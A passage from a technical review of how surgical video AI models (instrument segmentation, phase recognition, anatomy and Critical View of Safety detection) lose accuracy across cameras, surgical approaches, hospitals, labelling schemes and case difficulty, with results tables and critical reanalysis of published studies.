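| Karl Storz camera | 3 | 63 | 0.839 | 0.735 |
| Maryland forceps | 1 | 31 | 0.715 | 0.678 |
| Croce-Olmi forceps | 1 | 74 | 0.756 | 0.592 |
| Needle holder | 1 | 19 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| Stomach surgery | 5 | 65 | 0.782 | 0.565 |
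| Gallbladder surgery | 5 | 81 | 0.468 | 0.300 |
| Liver surgery | 6 | 77 | 0.513 | 0.319 |

On average, IoU fell from 0.887 to 0.671 with other cameras, 0.676 with other forceps and 0.395 in other operations. The loss was much smaller in stomach surgery than in gallbladder or liver surgery. Kitaguchi and colleagues attribute this to the background. In the gallbladder and liver operations, the instruments looked the same as in training, but the tissue behind them was visibly different.

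The Stryker camera has the higher mAP of the two new cameras but the lower IoU. Average precision cannot exceed recall, so an mAP of 0.893 means that the network outlined at least 89% of instruments with an IoU above 0.75. The average IoU over all instruments would then be at least 0.67, even if the network had missed the rest completely. The reported IoU of 0.608 must therefore reflect another kind of error, most likely extra low-confidence detections, which hardly affect average precision. If so, a higher confidence threshold might have recovered part of the loss, as new thresholds might in the study of enhancement settings.

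The test sets are small, and each new pair of forceps appeared in only one operation, so the result for the Croce-Olmi forceps may partly reflect one patient's anatomy or one surgeon's habits. The study's error ranges come from retraining the network and do not cover this uncertainty. Chance probably does not explain a fall of nearly 0.6 in both gallbladder and liver surgery, but the ranking of the two cameras, or of the three forceps, could easily change with new videos. Surgeons and hospitals may also have differed between the sets.

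The researchers also chose only images in which the instrument was clearly visible, and left out blurred and misty ones. This removes many of the frames on which a model is most likely to fail, so all the scores are probably higher than they would be on complete videos. Every image contained at least one instrument, so the scores do not account for false alarms in frames without instruments.

In the robot replays of Ding and colleagues, changing the animal tissue behind the instruments lowered the Dice score of UNet++ only slightly, whereas the IoU values that Kitaguchi and colleagues reported for other operations correspond to a fall in Dice from roughly 0.94 to 0.57. Training may explain part of this difference, because Ding and colleagues used general augmentation and Kitaguchi and colleagues only flipped their training images. The replayed task was also easier, because the networks had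 to find instruments but not identify them. The replays also kept the camera and instruments in the same positions, while a real change of operation brings new angles and distances as well as new tissue. New tissue alone may therefore do little harm to a model trained with good augmentation, and it would be wrong to blame the background for the whole drop in IoU to 0.395.

A representation that depends less on appearance can help models with types of operation absent from their training data. *Attachment Anchors* (2026) tested this with models that predict where a surgeon should grasp tissue in colorectal surgery. The model that used only the image performed worst on right hemicolectomy, the removal of the right side of the colon, which looked very different from the training data. Adding a description of the scene's local structure improved performance on this operation by 16.44%, the largest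 gain for any type of operation.

Another option is to train on many types of operation. *ATLAS* (2026) describes an anatomy segmentation model trained this way. On CholecSeg8k, a gallbladder removal dataset it had not trained on, the model matched the Dice score of one trained on that dataset. But its training set has more data on gallbladder removal than on any other operation, so this tested it on a new dataset, not a new type of operation. The researchers expect lower performance on operations with less data.

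### Laparoscopic, robotic and open surgery

Surgeons can often reach the target of an operation in different ways, called *surgical approaches*. They can remove a gallbladder, for example, by laparoscopic, robotic or open surgery. The videos show the same organ but differ in nearly everything else a model can use.

| | Laparoscopic | Robotic | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments | Long, straight shafts | Shafts with jointed, wrist-like tips | Hands and hand-held tools |
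| Movement | Pivots at the port | Pivots at the port, and the tip also bends | Free in all directions |
| Camera | Usually held by an assistant | Held by a robot arm that the surgeon controls | Above the table or on the surgeon's head |
| Field of view | Narrow and close, lit by the scope | Narrow and close, lit by the scope | Wide, lit by the room and surgical lamps |
| Staff in view | Rarely | Rarely | Often, including several people's hands |

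A laparoscopic camera drifts and shakes with the assistant's hand, whereas a robotic camera stays still until the surgeon moves it. A model that uses motion and is trained on robotic video can therefore learn that most movement comes from instruments or tissue, but in laparoscopic video the whole picture often moves with the camera.

Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Where It Moves, It Matters*, directly tested transfer from robotic to laparoscopic surgery. Their model, SurgRef, receives a video and a description such as "the tool grasping gallbladder", and outlines the instrument described. They trained it on robotic prostate removal and tested it, without further training, on laparoscopic gallbladder surgery. IoU fell from 0.70 on robotic video to 0.66 on laparoscopic video, while a second measure of overlap, region similarity, fell from 0.85 to 0.67. Region similarity is normally also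 IoU, but averaged differently, so the apparent loss may be 4 points or 18 depending on the averaging.

Neither figure isolates the effect of the surgical approach, because the organ, hospital and camera also changed. The descriptions also differed, because all those for the robotic videos described movement, compared with about a quarter of those for the gallbladder videos. Wei and colleagues did not test a model trained on laparoscopic video on the same gallbladder clips, which would have shown how much of the difference came from harder clips.

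Results from two da Vinci surgery datasets also suggest that a shared surgical approach does not guarantee good transfer. *SurgicalSAM* (2023), which adapts a segmentation foundation model, reports mean IoUs of only 0.57 and 0.46 when the model is trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

Wei and colleagues also found that their model depended on instrument names, which differ between hospitals. On another robotic dataset, a version trained with full descriptions averaged 0.88 for overlap and outline accuracy. When the researchers removed the names from the test descriptions, the score fell to 0.63. A version trained without names scored 0.80 on the full descriptions, so it had learned to use position and movement instead.

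To isolate the effect of the surgical approach, researchers would have to compare laparoscopic and robotic versions of the same operation, using the same labels. Suitable data are only starting to appear. *OmniRAS* (2026) introduces a phase recognition dataset of 51 robotic gallbladder operations and what its creators believe are the first labels of instrument, action and target for this operation on robotic video. Its labels divide the operation into eleven phases, while Cholec80 uses seven, so researchers would have to match the two schemes before comparing the datasets directly.

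Open surgery differs more. In *SurgAtlas*, Bellos, Hardin and colleagues (2026) collected 15,291 surgical videos from YouTube, 6,182 of open surgery and 9,109 of minimally invasive surgery. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model that processes images and text, on the minimally invasive videos alone, the open videos alone, and both. They tested the models on 2,890 questions about short clips, such as what the surgeon is doing or which structure is at risk. Two surgical residents had independently approved each question and answer, and a language model marked the responses. The researchers also tested phase recognition on EgoSurgery, a dataset of 20 open-surgery videos from cameras on surgeons' heads, without training on it.

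| Model | Minimally invasive questions | Open questions | EgoSurgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 24.0% | 19.9% | 43.8% |
| Trained on minimally invasive videos | 40.1% | 29.1% | 24.8% |
| Trained on open videos | 32.2% | 38.9% | 62.5% |
| Trained on both | 42.5% | 39.0% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.1, no added training | 40.4% | 37.0% | 55.9% |

Models trained on only one kind of surgery, open or minimally invasive, scored about 10 points lower on the other kind than models trained on both. Bellos and colleagues conclude that the models generalise poorly in both directions. However, training on open videos raised the score on minimally invasive questions by 8.2 points, about half the 16.1 points gained from training on minimally invasive videos, and the proportion was similar in the other direction. Some of the gain across kinds of surgery may have little to do with vision, because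 the same automatic process wrote the training and test questions, so training on either kind also teaches the expected style of answer.

On the head-mounted video, training on minimally invasive videos alone lowered accuracy to 24.8%, from 43.8% with no surgical training (the paper's text gives 47.8%). Head-mounted cameras record staff, changing light and the room around the patient, and video from inside the body contains almost none of this. Training on open videos alone also beat training on both types by 6 points, even though the combined set contained all the same open videos. With only 20 videos, that difference is uncertain.

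The two groups of videos differ in their mix of operations as well as in surgical approach. For example, open surgery is common in heart, transplant and bone surgery. The 10-point loss therefore combines the effects of both differences. The minimally invasive group also contains similar numbers of laparoscopic and robotic videos, so the experiment does not compare those two approaches.

### General and specialised models on new operations

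Large general models are trained on far more varied images than any surgical model, so they might depend less on a particular hospital's tissue, angles and brands. Skobelev, Fithian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Comparative Study in Surgical AI* on the basic task of listing the instruments in a frame.

The main dataset, SDSC-EEA, has 67,634 frames from 66 operations in which neurosurgeons reached the base of the skull through the nose. Ten surgeons at seven institutions in the United States, France and Spain donated the videos. The labels cover 31 classes of instrument, and annotators without clinical experience applied them with near-perfect accuracy after brief training. The second dataset, CholecT50, covers 50 laparoscopic gallbladder operations and six instruments.

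The researchers trained separate models for each dataset and tested them on held-out operations, 13 from SDSC-EEA and 10 from CholecT50. The test operations were of types the fine-tuned models had been trained on, and the same surgeons could appear in training and testing. The main measure was exact match, so if a frame shows a drill and a suction tube, the model must list both and nothing else.

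| Model | SDSC-EEA | CholecT50 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering with the most common set | 13.4% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, not fine-tuned | 9.8% | 6.9% |
| Best general model, not fine-tuned | 14.5% | 69.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned | 51.1% | 83.0% |
| YOLOv12-m, trained on the dataset | 54.7% | 81.4% |

On SDSC-EEA, the researchers tested 19 general models with public weights and 2 to 235 billion parameters. Only the largest, Qwen3-VL-235B, did better than always giving the most common answer, and only narrowly. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, did worse than Gemma itself, at 6.4%. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from sending these videos to companies that offer models only through their own services, so they compared those models on CholecT50. Gemini 3 Flash Preview reached 69.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 66.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 52.4%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6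 did worse than always giving the most common answer. CholecT50 is public and may have been in these models' training data. The models date from early 2026, so their scores are little evidence of the limits of newer models. Models of the same generation differed by nearly 40 points, so general ability alone did not guarantee success.

Fine-tuning improved performance much more than using a larger model did. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) reports a similar result for robotic surgery. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 performed about as well as Grounding DINO, a dedicated object detector.

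Skobelev and colleagues emphasise that YOLOv12-m, a specialised detector with 26 million parameters, matched or beat a fine-tuned Gemma model a thousand times larger. This is true on SDSC-EEA, but Gemma was slightly ahead on CholecT50. YOLO also had better labels, with a box around each instrument, while Gemma's only listed the instruments in the frame. Boxes tie a label to the instrument's own pixels, which may make the model rely less on background cues. When the researchers trained another small network, ResNet-50, on the lists alone, it reached only 39.6% on SDSC-EEA, well below Gemma.

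The decision threshold also explains part of Gemma's deficit. On SDSC-EEA, Gemma found only 5% of surgical knives and YOLO found 90%, yet their AUCs for knives were 0.94 and 0.95. Gemma therefore ranked the frames almost as reliably as YOLO, but rarely gave those with a knife a probability above the fixed threshold of 0.5. A separate threshold for each instrument, chosen on other operations, would probably have narrowed the gap. YOLO's 3.6-point lead is also less certain than the published error ranges suggest, because they were calculated as if the 20,016 frames from 13 operations were independent.

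Skobelev and colleagues also tested whether more trainable parameters would help. They fine-tuned Gemma with low-rank adaptation, which freezes each large weight matrix and adds to it the product of two thin trainable matrices. The first has r columns and the second has r rows, so the number of trainable parameters is proportional to r. Increasing r from 2 to 1,024 raised the number of trainable parameters from 4.7 million to 2.4 billion. On SDSC-EEA, exact match on the training operations rose from 36% to 99%, but on new operations it never exceeded 40%. On CholecT50, accuracy on new operations rose from 65% to 85%.

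The researchers conclude from the SDSC-EEA result that computing power alone cannot overcome distribution shift, but longer training seems to have helped considerably on new operations. The models in that comparison made three passes through the training data, whereas their model in the table, with the same r, reached 51.1% after ten passes. Other settings may also have differed.

A shortage of training examples is a more convincing explanation for many of the remaining errors. The aspirating dissector appeared in 88 training frames and 2,319 test frames, and the suction microdebrider in 94 and 497. A version of Gemma fine-tuned to write out its answers missed every microdebrider. Other instruments, such as one type of ultrasonic tip, appeared in nearly 2,000 training frames but never in the test operations. These imbalances arise because surgeons use many of the instruments in only a few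 operations, so even 53 training operations of a single type may contain almost no examples of a tool used for much of the next operation. CholecT50 has fewer instruments, spread more evenly over its operations, which probably explains much of why scores on it are higher. But the number of classes is not the only factor. On SurgVU, which has 17 instruments, SDSC and Chicago Booth's *Surgical video understanding baselines* gives an exact match of 51.8% for YOLOv12-m, slightly below its score on the 31 classes of SDSC-EEA.

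## Differences in surgical workflow and labelling between hospitals

Surgeons at two hospitals may do the parts of the same operation in a different order, or leave some out. A phase recognition model trained at one hospital can then fail at the other even when every frame resembles its training data. Its score can also fall simply because the two hospitals define or label the phases differently.

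### How a temporal network learns one hospital's order

Most phase recognition models, like EndoNet, pass the features of single frames to a temporal model. *Multi-Task Temporal Convolutional Networks for Joint Recognition of Surgical Phases and Steps* (2021) introduced one such design, MTMS-TCN, whose temporal model is also a neural network. Its convolutional network first learns from separate frames, and the temporal network then learns from the resulting features. Each layer of the temporal network combines features from several moments, and the gaps between these moments grow exponentially from layer to layer. For example, if each layer combines three moments and the gap starts at one second and doubles with each layer, ten layers reach back 2 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 2,046 seconds, or about 34 minutes.

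This network learns the order of phases from the training videos because doing so reduces its errors on them. In gastric bypass surgery, surgeons in Strasbourg divide the omentum, a fatty apron that hangs from the stomach, in 95% of operations, while surgeons in Bern do so in 36%. Suppose the surgeon either divides the omentum next or goes straight on to join the stomach to the bowel, and the current image is three times as likely during the joining as during the division. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the surgeon is dividing the omentum is 86% with Strasbourg's frequencies and 16% with Bern's. Training pushes a temporal network's output towards the same result, although the network does not carry out this calculation explicitly. If it learned Strasbourg's frequencies, it would label such images as division of the omentum and be wrong about 84% of the time in Bern.

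Cholec80, the usual benchmark, favours models that rely on the order of surgical phases. *Surgical Phase Recognition* (Kirtac, Aydin et al., 2022) points out that the dataset's creators left out videos with unusual phases. As a result, four of Cholec80's phases are followed by the same phase in over 99% of cases. *SWAG* (2024), which predicts upcoming phases, reports that a simple baseline did well on Cholec80 because of this regularity but lost its advantage on more variable hysterectomy videos.

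Kirtac and colleagues collected all 384 available videos of gallbladder removal from five years at the university hospital in Bern and found a much less regular sequence of phases. Surgeons often went back and forth between clipping and cutting. They X-rayed the bile ducts in 47 operations, and in 68 they performed procedures unrelated to the gallbladder, which could begin after many different phases.

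### Gastric bypass in Bern and Strasbourg

*Challenges in multi-centric generalization* (Lavanchy, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) measured how a model performs when it is moved between two hospitals with different workflows. Its dataset, MultiBypass140, contains 70 videos from the University Hospital of Strasbourg and 70 from Bern University Hospital. All show laparoscopic Roux-en-Y gastric bypass, in which the surgeon makes a small pouch from the top of the stomach and connects it to the small bowel. Two experienced surgeons labelled the videos with 12 phases and 46 finer steps.

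The average operation took 111 minutes and had ten phases in Strasbourg, compared with 73 minutes and eight phases in Bern. An earlier study of the labelling scheme, *Proposal and multicentric validation of a laparoscopic Roux-en-Y gastric bypass surgery ontology* (Lavanchy, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), counted the omissions in all the Bern videos and 40 of those from Strasbourg. Strasbourg's surgeons divided the omentum more often and nearly always closed two gaps through which bowel could later slip. The first gap, Petersen's space, was closed in 98% of operations in Strasbourg and 16% in Bern. The second, in the tissue that carries the bowel's blood vessels, was closed in 100% in Strasbourg and 21% in Bern.

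For each hospital, the researchers used 40 videos for training, 10 for validation and 20 for testing. They trained MTMS-TCN on the Bern videos, the Strasbourg videos and both together, and tested each version in seven combinations. This table shows six of these combinations, with phase accuracy followed by F1, both in per cent. F1 is averaged over the phases within each video, then over videos.

| Training videos | Tested on Bern | Tested on Strasbourg |
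|---|---|---|
| Bern | 85.3 / 62.4 | 64.4 / 33.1 |
| Strasbourg | 72.4 / 39.1 | 90.2 / 79.9 |
| Both | 85.6 / 60.6 | 90.2 / 81.9 |

In the seventh combination, the jointly trained model scored 87.9 and 71.3 on all 40 test videos. These scores are the averages of the bottom row, so they add no information.

Comparisons within a column are the fairest because the test videos stay the same. Replacing the local model with one from the other hospital lowered accuracy by 13 points on Bern's videos and 26 on Strasbourg's, and lowered F1 by 23 and 47 points. The gap between one model's scores at the two hospitals also reflects the difference in difficulty between the two sets of videos. Bern's videos appear to be harder, since even the model trained there had an F1 of only 62.4 on them. Lavanchy and colleagues attribute this to Bern's more variable workflow, which leaves few examples of some phases.

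### What joint training shows

With joint training, phase F1 was 2.1 points higher in Strasbourg and 1.8 points lower in Bern than with training at each hospital separately. F1 for the finer steps also rose slightly in Strasbourg and fell slightly in Bern. With 20 test videos per hospital, the standard error of Bern's F1 is about 3 points, so none of these changes is convincing. The paper's abstract states that joint training outperformed separate training, but its discussion more accurately describes the results as close to those of local training.

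Joint training also used 80 videos instead of 40, so any benefit could come from more data as well as more variety. A fairer test would train on 20 videos from each hospital. But the extra data isn't needed to explain why the joint model did so much better than a model trained only on the other hospital's videos, because 40 local videos were enough to reach the same level and adding 40 from elsewhere changed little. The joint model had also trained on videos from both test hospitals, so its scores don't measure performance at an unseen hospital.

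### Does the loss come from the images or the order?

Lavanchy and colleagues suggest that performance drops between hospitals because instruments, lighting and patients change the images, and because differences in workflow change the order of events. They did not separate the two effects, but they also tested the convolutional network alone, which labels each frame independently and so cannot have learned the order of events.

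| Tested on | Trained on | Frame-only model (accuracy / F1) | Temporal model (accuracy / F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg | Strasbourg | 82.5 / 71.1 | 90.2 / 79.9 |
| Strasbourg | Bern | 57.3 / 32.7 | 64.4 / 33.1 |
| Bern | Bern | 74.5 / 42.4 | 85.3 / 62.4 |
| Bern | Strasbourg | 56.7 / 29.5 | 72.4 / 39.1 |

The frame-only model's accuracy fell by 25 points in Strasbourg and 18 in Bern, compared with 26 and 13 for the temporal model. If the learned order were the main problem, the frame-only model should have transferred much better, so most of the loss in accuracy arises before the temporal network is applied. Adding the temporal network raised accuracy by 7 to 16 points even at the other hospital.

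The temporal network's results are less favourable when measured by F1. In Strasbourg, the network added 9 F1 points for the model trained locally but only 0.4 for the model from Bern. In Bern, it added 20 points for the local model and 10 for the one from Strasbourg. Accuracy depends mostly on long phases that both hospitals perform, while F1 gives short and rare phases the same weight as long ones. Knowledge of the phase order thus seems to transfer for the main course of the operation, but less well for the phases on which the hospitals differ.

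The frame-only model does not isolate the effect of appearance, however, because workflow also determines which examples a model learns from. At the rates above, only six or seven of Bern's 40 training videos would show the closure of Petersen's space. A typical Strasbourg operation has ten phases, three of which Bern often omits. If the Bern model had missed all three but matched the Strasbourg model on the other seven, F1 would have fallen from 80 to about 56, assuming all phases were equally easy. It actually fell to 33. Part of the remaining loss arises because frames from a missed phase become false positives for other phases, but the model probably also did worse on phases that are routine at both hospitals.

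*Recognizing Surgical Phases Anywhere* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to changing the order alone. Its method starts with a general surgical model and a few labelled images from the hospital where it will be used. The hospital also supplies a graph that shows which phase may follow which, and how long each may last. The method generates artificial phase sequences by following random paths through this graph, then trains a diffusion model to remove noise added to them. For a real operation, the diffusion model turns noisy frame-by-frame predictions into a sequence that fits the graph.

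The graph is separate from the part that reads images, so the researchers could replace one hospital's graph with the other's. These are the F1 scores, in per cent, with the larger set of labelled images:

| Tested on | No graph | Own graph | Other hospital's graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg | 43.3 | 55.8 | 42.9 |
| Bern | 29.1 | 43.5 | 45.4 |

Using another hospital's graph of phase order can reduce performance, but the effect depends on the direction of transfer. In Strasbourg, replacing the local graph with Bern's lowered performance by 13 points, which removed the whole benefit of using phase order. In Bern, Strasbourg's graph worked at least as well as the local one. One possible reason is that Strasbourg's routine includes most of what Bern's surgeons do, while Bern's graph may fit poorly with phases that Strasbourg's surgeons hardly ever skip.

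Yuan and colleagues also report that their method beat a fully trained model in Bern, with an F1 of 43.5 against 42.4. The 42.4 is from the frame-only model of Lavanchy and colleagues, whose temporal model reached 62.4.

### Prostate removal in three cities

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming artificial intelligence for cross-centre analysis of robotic prostatectomy workflows*, compared hospitals in London, Milan and Beijing using 114 recordings of robotic prostate removal. They trained a separate model at each hospital, then tested all three on the same nine London recordings. The London model was 93.0% accurate, the Milan model 72.3% and the Beijing model 62.7%.

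The order of phases was the same in all 39 London recordings, but it varied within the other two hospitals. In 27 of Beijing's 35 operations, but none of London's, surgeons freed the tip of the prostate before cutting through the front of the bladder neck. On the London videos, the Beijing model mislabelled 73% of the frames of this cut as an earlier task, freeing the bladder. The model could have made this mistake because it had learned to label the cut only after the tip was free, or because it could not distinguish the two phases visually. Liu and colleagues did not test a frame-only version. They note that they cannot separate the causes because technique, training data and image networks all differed.

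A model from another hospital can also detect most of a surgical phase and still overestimate its length. The Beijing model found 97% of the frames in which London surgeons were freeing the bladder, but it also gave that label to many other frames, so it estimated the phase at 26.0 minutes on average instead of 16.8. This error would mislead a hospital that uses such models to compare operating times.

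Averaging the Milan and Beijing models' probabilities raised accuracy to 75.4%, but this improvement over the Milan model alone could be due to chance. Recall for freeing the bladder rose from the Milan model's 55% to 94%, while recall for dissecting behind the bladder neck fell from 49% to 26%.

### When the labels differ

All these scores treat the human labels as correct, so a difference in definitions, like the one between Cholec80 and HeiChole over instrument shafts, counts as model error.

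Even surgeons who use the same definitions mark phase boundaries at slightly different times. In Lavanchy and colleagues' 2022 study, two surgeons labelled the same ten videos from each hospital, and their phase changes were 9 seconds apart on average. This matters most for short phases. In Cholec80, five of the seven phases have a median length of about one to two minutes (Funke, Rivoir and Speidel, 2023, *Metrics Matter in Surgical Phase Recognition*). If one surgeon marks both ends of a 60-second phase 10 seconds later than another, the two labels share 50 seconds, which gives an F1 of 0.83. The same delay in a 14-minute phase gives 0.99. A model that perfectly reproduced the first surgeon's labels would therefore appear weak on short phases when tested against the second surgeon's.

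Some researchers try to allow for this by ignoring certain errors near phase changes. Funke and colleagues warn that others do not, which makes many published scores impossible to compare. Reinke and colleagues show that different versions of this allowance give substantially different results for the same predictions. A small allowance also leaves most of the disagreement in place. When Lavanchy and colleagues allowed 5 seconds, the F1 between their two surgeons rose only from 89.2% to 90.7%. A larger allowance would hide more real errors. *Automatic recognition of anatomical structures and surgical phases*, a study of robotic surgery on the oesophagus, found that its models' errors occurred mainly near phase changes. These errors could come from uncertain labels, models that react late, or both.

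Some activities have no clear boundary because surgeons do them together. In the robotic gallbladder data of *OmniRAS*, two raters independently relabelled a tenth of the video. Five phases around Calot's triangle that overlap in time accounted for 82% of the remaining disagreement. Even when these five were merged into one, average agreement was 0.833 (1 is perfect), so coarser labels do not remove all the disagreement.

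Hospitals and research groups may also define different phases. A review that Lavanchy and colleagues cite found eight sets of phase definitions for gallbladder removal. Cholec80 treats clipping and cutting as one phase, while Kirtac and colleagues separate them because their surgeons alternated between the two. Researchers can merge the separate labels to test a Cholec80 model, but they cannot split that model's single output into two phases. In the prostate study, Beijing's labels included a local phase that London's did not, so any London frame that the model assigned to that phase counted as an error, whatever the surgeon was doing.

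*A Standardized Temporal Segmentation Framework and Annotation Resource Library in Robotic Surgery* proposes five broad phases for all robotic operations: exposure, dissection, transection, reconstruction and extraction. Each phase contains more specific steps. The phases can recur and appear in any order, so hospitals with different workflows could use the same definitions.

Quality checks can also make a dataset less representative. For *Artificial intelligence for phase recognition in complex laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, two surgeons labelled each video, and the researchers excluded 77 videos from the main analysis because the surgeons agreed on less than 80% of the frames, leaving 371. The excluded sixth probably contained many of the operations with the least clear workflow, so the model's score on the rest may overstate its performance. Other datasets include no measure of uncertainty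 in the labels. *Video Dataset for Surgical Phase, Keypoint, and Instrument Recognition in Laparoscopic Surgery* (2025), for example, describes repeated checks of its phase labels but doesn't report how many needed correction.

### Training on expert and consensus labels

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Generalization Performance of Surgical Phase Recognition with Expert-Generated Annotations*, tested how much the choice of labels affects a model. They had specialists produce two revised sets of labels for 24 Cholec80 videos, tying each phase to visible events. For example, the clipping and cutting phase began when the first clip applier appeared and ended when the next tool touched tissue after the cut. They trained three networks on each set of labels, using six different splits into 20 training and 4 test videos.

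The results do not clearly favour the revised labels. These are the averages over the six splits, with mAP in per cent:

| Network | Original labels | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D-CNN-LSTM | 61.1 | 59.1 | 61.0 |
| 3D-ResNet | 60.5 | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| ECO | 63.8 | 65.8 | 63.3 |

The paper reports 67.6 for 3D-ResNet with the second revision, which would be the largest gain in the experiment, but the six results it gives for that setting average 62.1. With the corrected average, the differences are at most 2 points and go in both directions.

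The second experiment used 40 robotic operations for stomach cancer, with 27 classes of activity. Four specialists labelled every video independently, and a fifth settled any disagreements to produce consensus labels. The researchers trained each of the three networks on the consensus labels and, separately, on each specialist's own labels, using three splits with five test videos each. Training on the consensus labels gave the higher score in all 36 comparisons, by 3.8 points on average and 8.4 at most.

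This advantage is consistent, but it does not prove that the consensus model recognised surgery better. The paper does not make clear which labels each test used as the reference. If every model was tested against the consensus labels, the consensus model had an advantage because it had learned the same definitions. If each model was tested against the kind of labels it was trained on, the consensus labels may have been more regular and so easier to predict. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to test all the models against several independent sets of labels.

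For the gastric bypass experiment, the agreement between surgeons roughly limits how much of the loss could come from labelling. The two surgeons in the 2022 study gave the same phase label 97.4% of the time in Strasbourg's videos and 96.0% in Bern's. Even if each had labelled only one hospital's videos for the later experiment, their differences would explain about 3 of the 26 points of accuracy lost in Strasbourg and 4 of the 13 lost in Bern. For F1, they would explain about 7 of the 47 points lost in Strasbourg and 14 of the 23 lost in Bern. Labelling could therefore matter a good deal for rare phases in Bern, even though both surgeons used the same written definitions.

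## Patients, surgeons and case difficulty

Patients differ in disease, build and anatomy, so distribution shift can occur between operations even within the same hospital. Most of the evidence comes from gallbladder removal, for which surgeons have standard scales for rating difficulty.

### What a difficult operation changes

The Parkland Grading Scale rates inflammation from the surgeon's first view of the gallbladder. In the version in *Utility of the Parkland Grading Scale to determine intraoperative challenges*, a normal gallbladder is grade 1 and a red or distended one is grade 3. It is grade 4 if adhesions (bands of tissue that bind organs together) hide most of it, and grade 5 if they hide all of it, if it has perforated, or if part of it has died. Operating time and blood loss are poorer measures of difficulty because, as *Can the parkland grading scale predict the difficulty of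 laparoscopic cholecystectomy?* points out, an unskilled surgeon may be slow and cause more bleeding even when inflammation is mild.

Severe inflammation can leave scar tissue. *Development of an artificial intelligence system to indicate intraoperative findings of scarring* (Orimoto, Hirashita and colleagues, 2025) describes scarring as fibrosis that has disrupted the layers of the gallbladder wall, which surgeons normally follow as they dissect. A model that has learned to recognise those layers cannot find them in such tissue, even in a sharper image.

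Fat covers the duct and artery until the surgeon clears it, so operations on patients with more abdominal fat tend to contain more frames in which even an expert could not outline these structures. In patients who bleed easily, such as those taking blood thinners, blood hides the tissue more often and the surgeon spends more time on suction and coagulation.

Unusual anatomy can change which answer is correct. Major bile duct injuries typically happen because the surgeon mistakes the main bile duct for the gallbladder's duct. Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, cite an analysis that attributed 97% of 252 injuries to a visual illusion. A model works from the same picture as the surgeon, so it may make the same mistake at the same moment.

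Difficulty also changes the course of the operation. If the surgeon cannot safely expose the duct, the alternatives include dissecting from the top of the gallbladder downwards, leaving part of it behind, or converting to open surgery. Surgeons used these "bailout procedures" in 8 of the 21 scarred cases on which Orimoto and colleagues trained their model. The timing shifts even without a bailout. Kardish, Ortenzi and colleagues (2026) studied 632 appendix removals in *AI-based disease severity grading predicts complications in laparoscopic appendectomy*. In the quarter with severe disease, surgeons took a median of 26 minutes to expose the base of the appendix properly, compared with 13 minutes in the rest. Severe disease can therefore change the images, the class frequencies and the order of events together.

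Inflammation can be common. At a hospital in Tel Aviv, 83.5% of 279 consecutive gallbladder removals had a Parkland grade of 3 or more. Extreme cases are scarcer. Orimoto and colleagues found scarring in only 21 of the 158 operations for acute inflammation that their hospital had on video from a 14-year period. Scarring also distorts each gallbladder differently, so a model probably needs more examples of scarred gallbladders than of normal ones to reach the same accuracy.

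### Accuracy in difficult cases and other hospitals

*AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation* (Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri, 2026) tested a commercial system on the Tel Aviv operations. The system had not trained on these videos. Three surgeons decided by majority vote whether each operation had achieved the Critical View of Safety (CVS). The system's own Parkland grades divided the operations into 46 mild and 233 severe cases. The table gives the AUC for each group.

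| Judgement | Mild (grades 1–2) | Severe (grades 3–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatocystic triangle cleared | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Lower gallbladder separated | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Only two structures enter | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Full CVS achieved | 0.87 | 0.76 |

The largest drop was for clearing the triangle, the criterion that depends most directly on telling cleared tissue from fat and scar. Less certain labels may explain part of the drop, since all three surgeons agreed in 85% of mild operations but only 73% of severe ones. The threshold may also explain some of it. The system outputs only yes or no, so its AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity (70% and 86% over all cases) and, unlike the AUCs in the endoscopy studies, depends on where the developers set the threshold.

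Phase recognition shows a similar decline. *Artificial intelligence for phase recognition in complex laparoscopic cholecystectomy* rates operations from 1 to 5 for complexity. Accuracy fell from 92% at level 1 to 88% at level 3 and 81% at levels 4 and 5, whereas agreement between surgeons fell only from 92% to 90%. However, the researchers had removed the videos on which surgeons disagreed most, which keeps the agreement figure high. Only 12 of the 77 test operations were at levels 4 and 5. The complexity rating also counts complications and partial removals, so the lower accuracy reflects unusual workflow as well as unusual images. Accuracy during dissection of Calot's triangle stayed at 92% in complex operations, so the extra errors were in other phases.

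The same researchers trained on data from four hospitals and tested on the fifth, repeating this for each hospital. Accuracy ranged from 79% to 89%, 2 to 7 points lower than when the training data included the test hospital. In this dataset, accuracy fell more between the simplest and most complex operations than it did when testing at a new hospital.

Cosma and colleagues describe GoNoGoNet, an anatomy model that marks where dissection is safe and where it is dangerous. On external videos, its F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.58 for safe zones but only from 0.83 to 0.80 for dangerous ones. Corallino, Balla and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures*, report that sensitivity fell from 69% to 52% for safe zones and stayed at 80% for dangerous ones. The additional misses were therefore in safe zones, which is the more cautious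 kind of error. But the external test excluded operations with a poor view of the hepatocystic triangle, so it provides little evidence about the cases in which a surgeon would most want such a map.

The EndoDigest system extracts a video clip for checking the CVS by locating the moment when the surgeon cuts the gallbladder's duct. Cosma and colleagues report that 91% of its clips were adequate for this purpose in the first test and 75% in a later test at four centres. The average error in timing the cut rose from 63 to 124 seconds.

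Orimoto and colleagues tested their scar model only on videos from other centres, where its average Dice score against three outside surgeons was 0.61. It did worst where blood had pooled over the gallbladder and where scarring was mild. Every test operation involved scarring, so the test did not measure how often the model would report scars in patients who have none.

### What a verdict means when success is rarer

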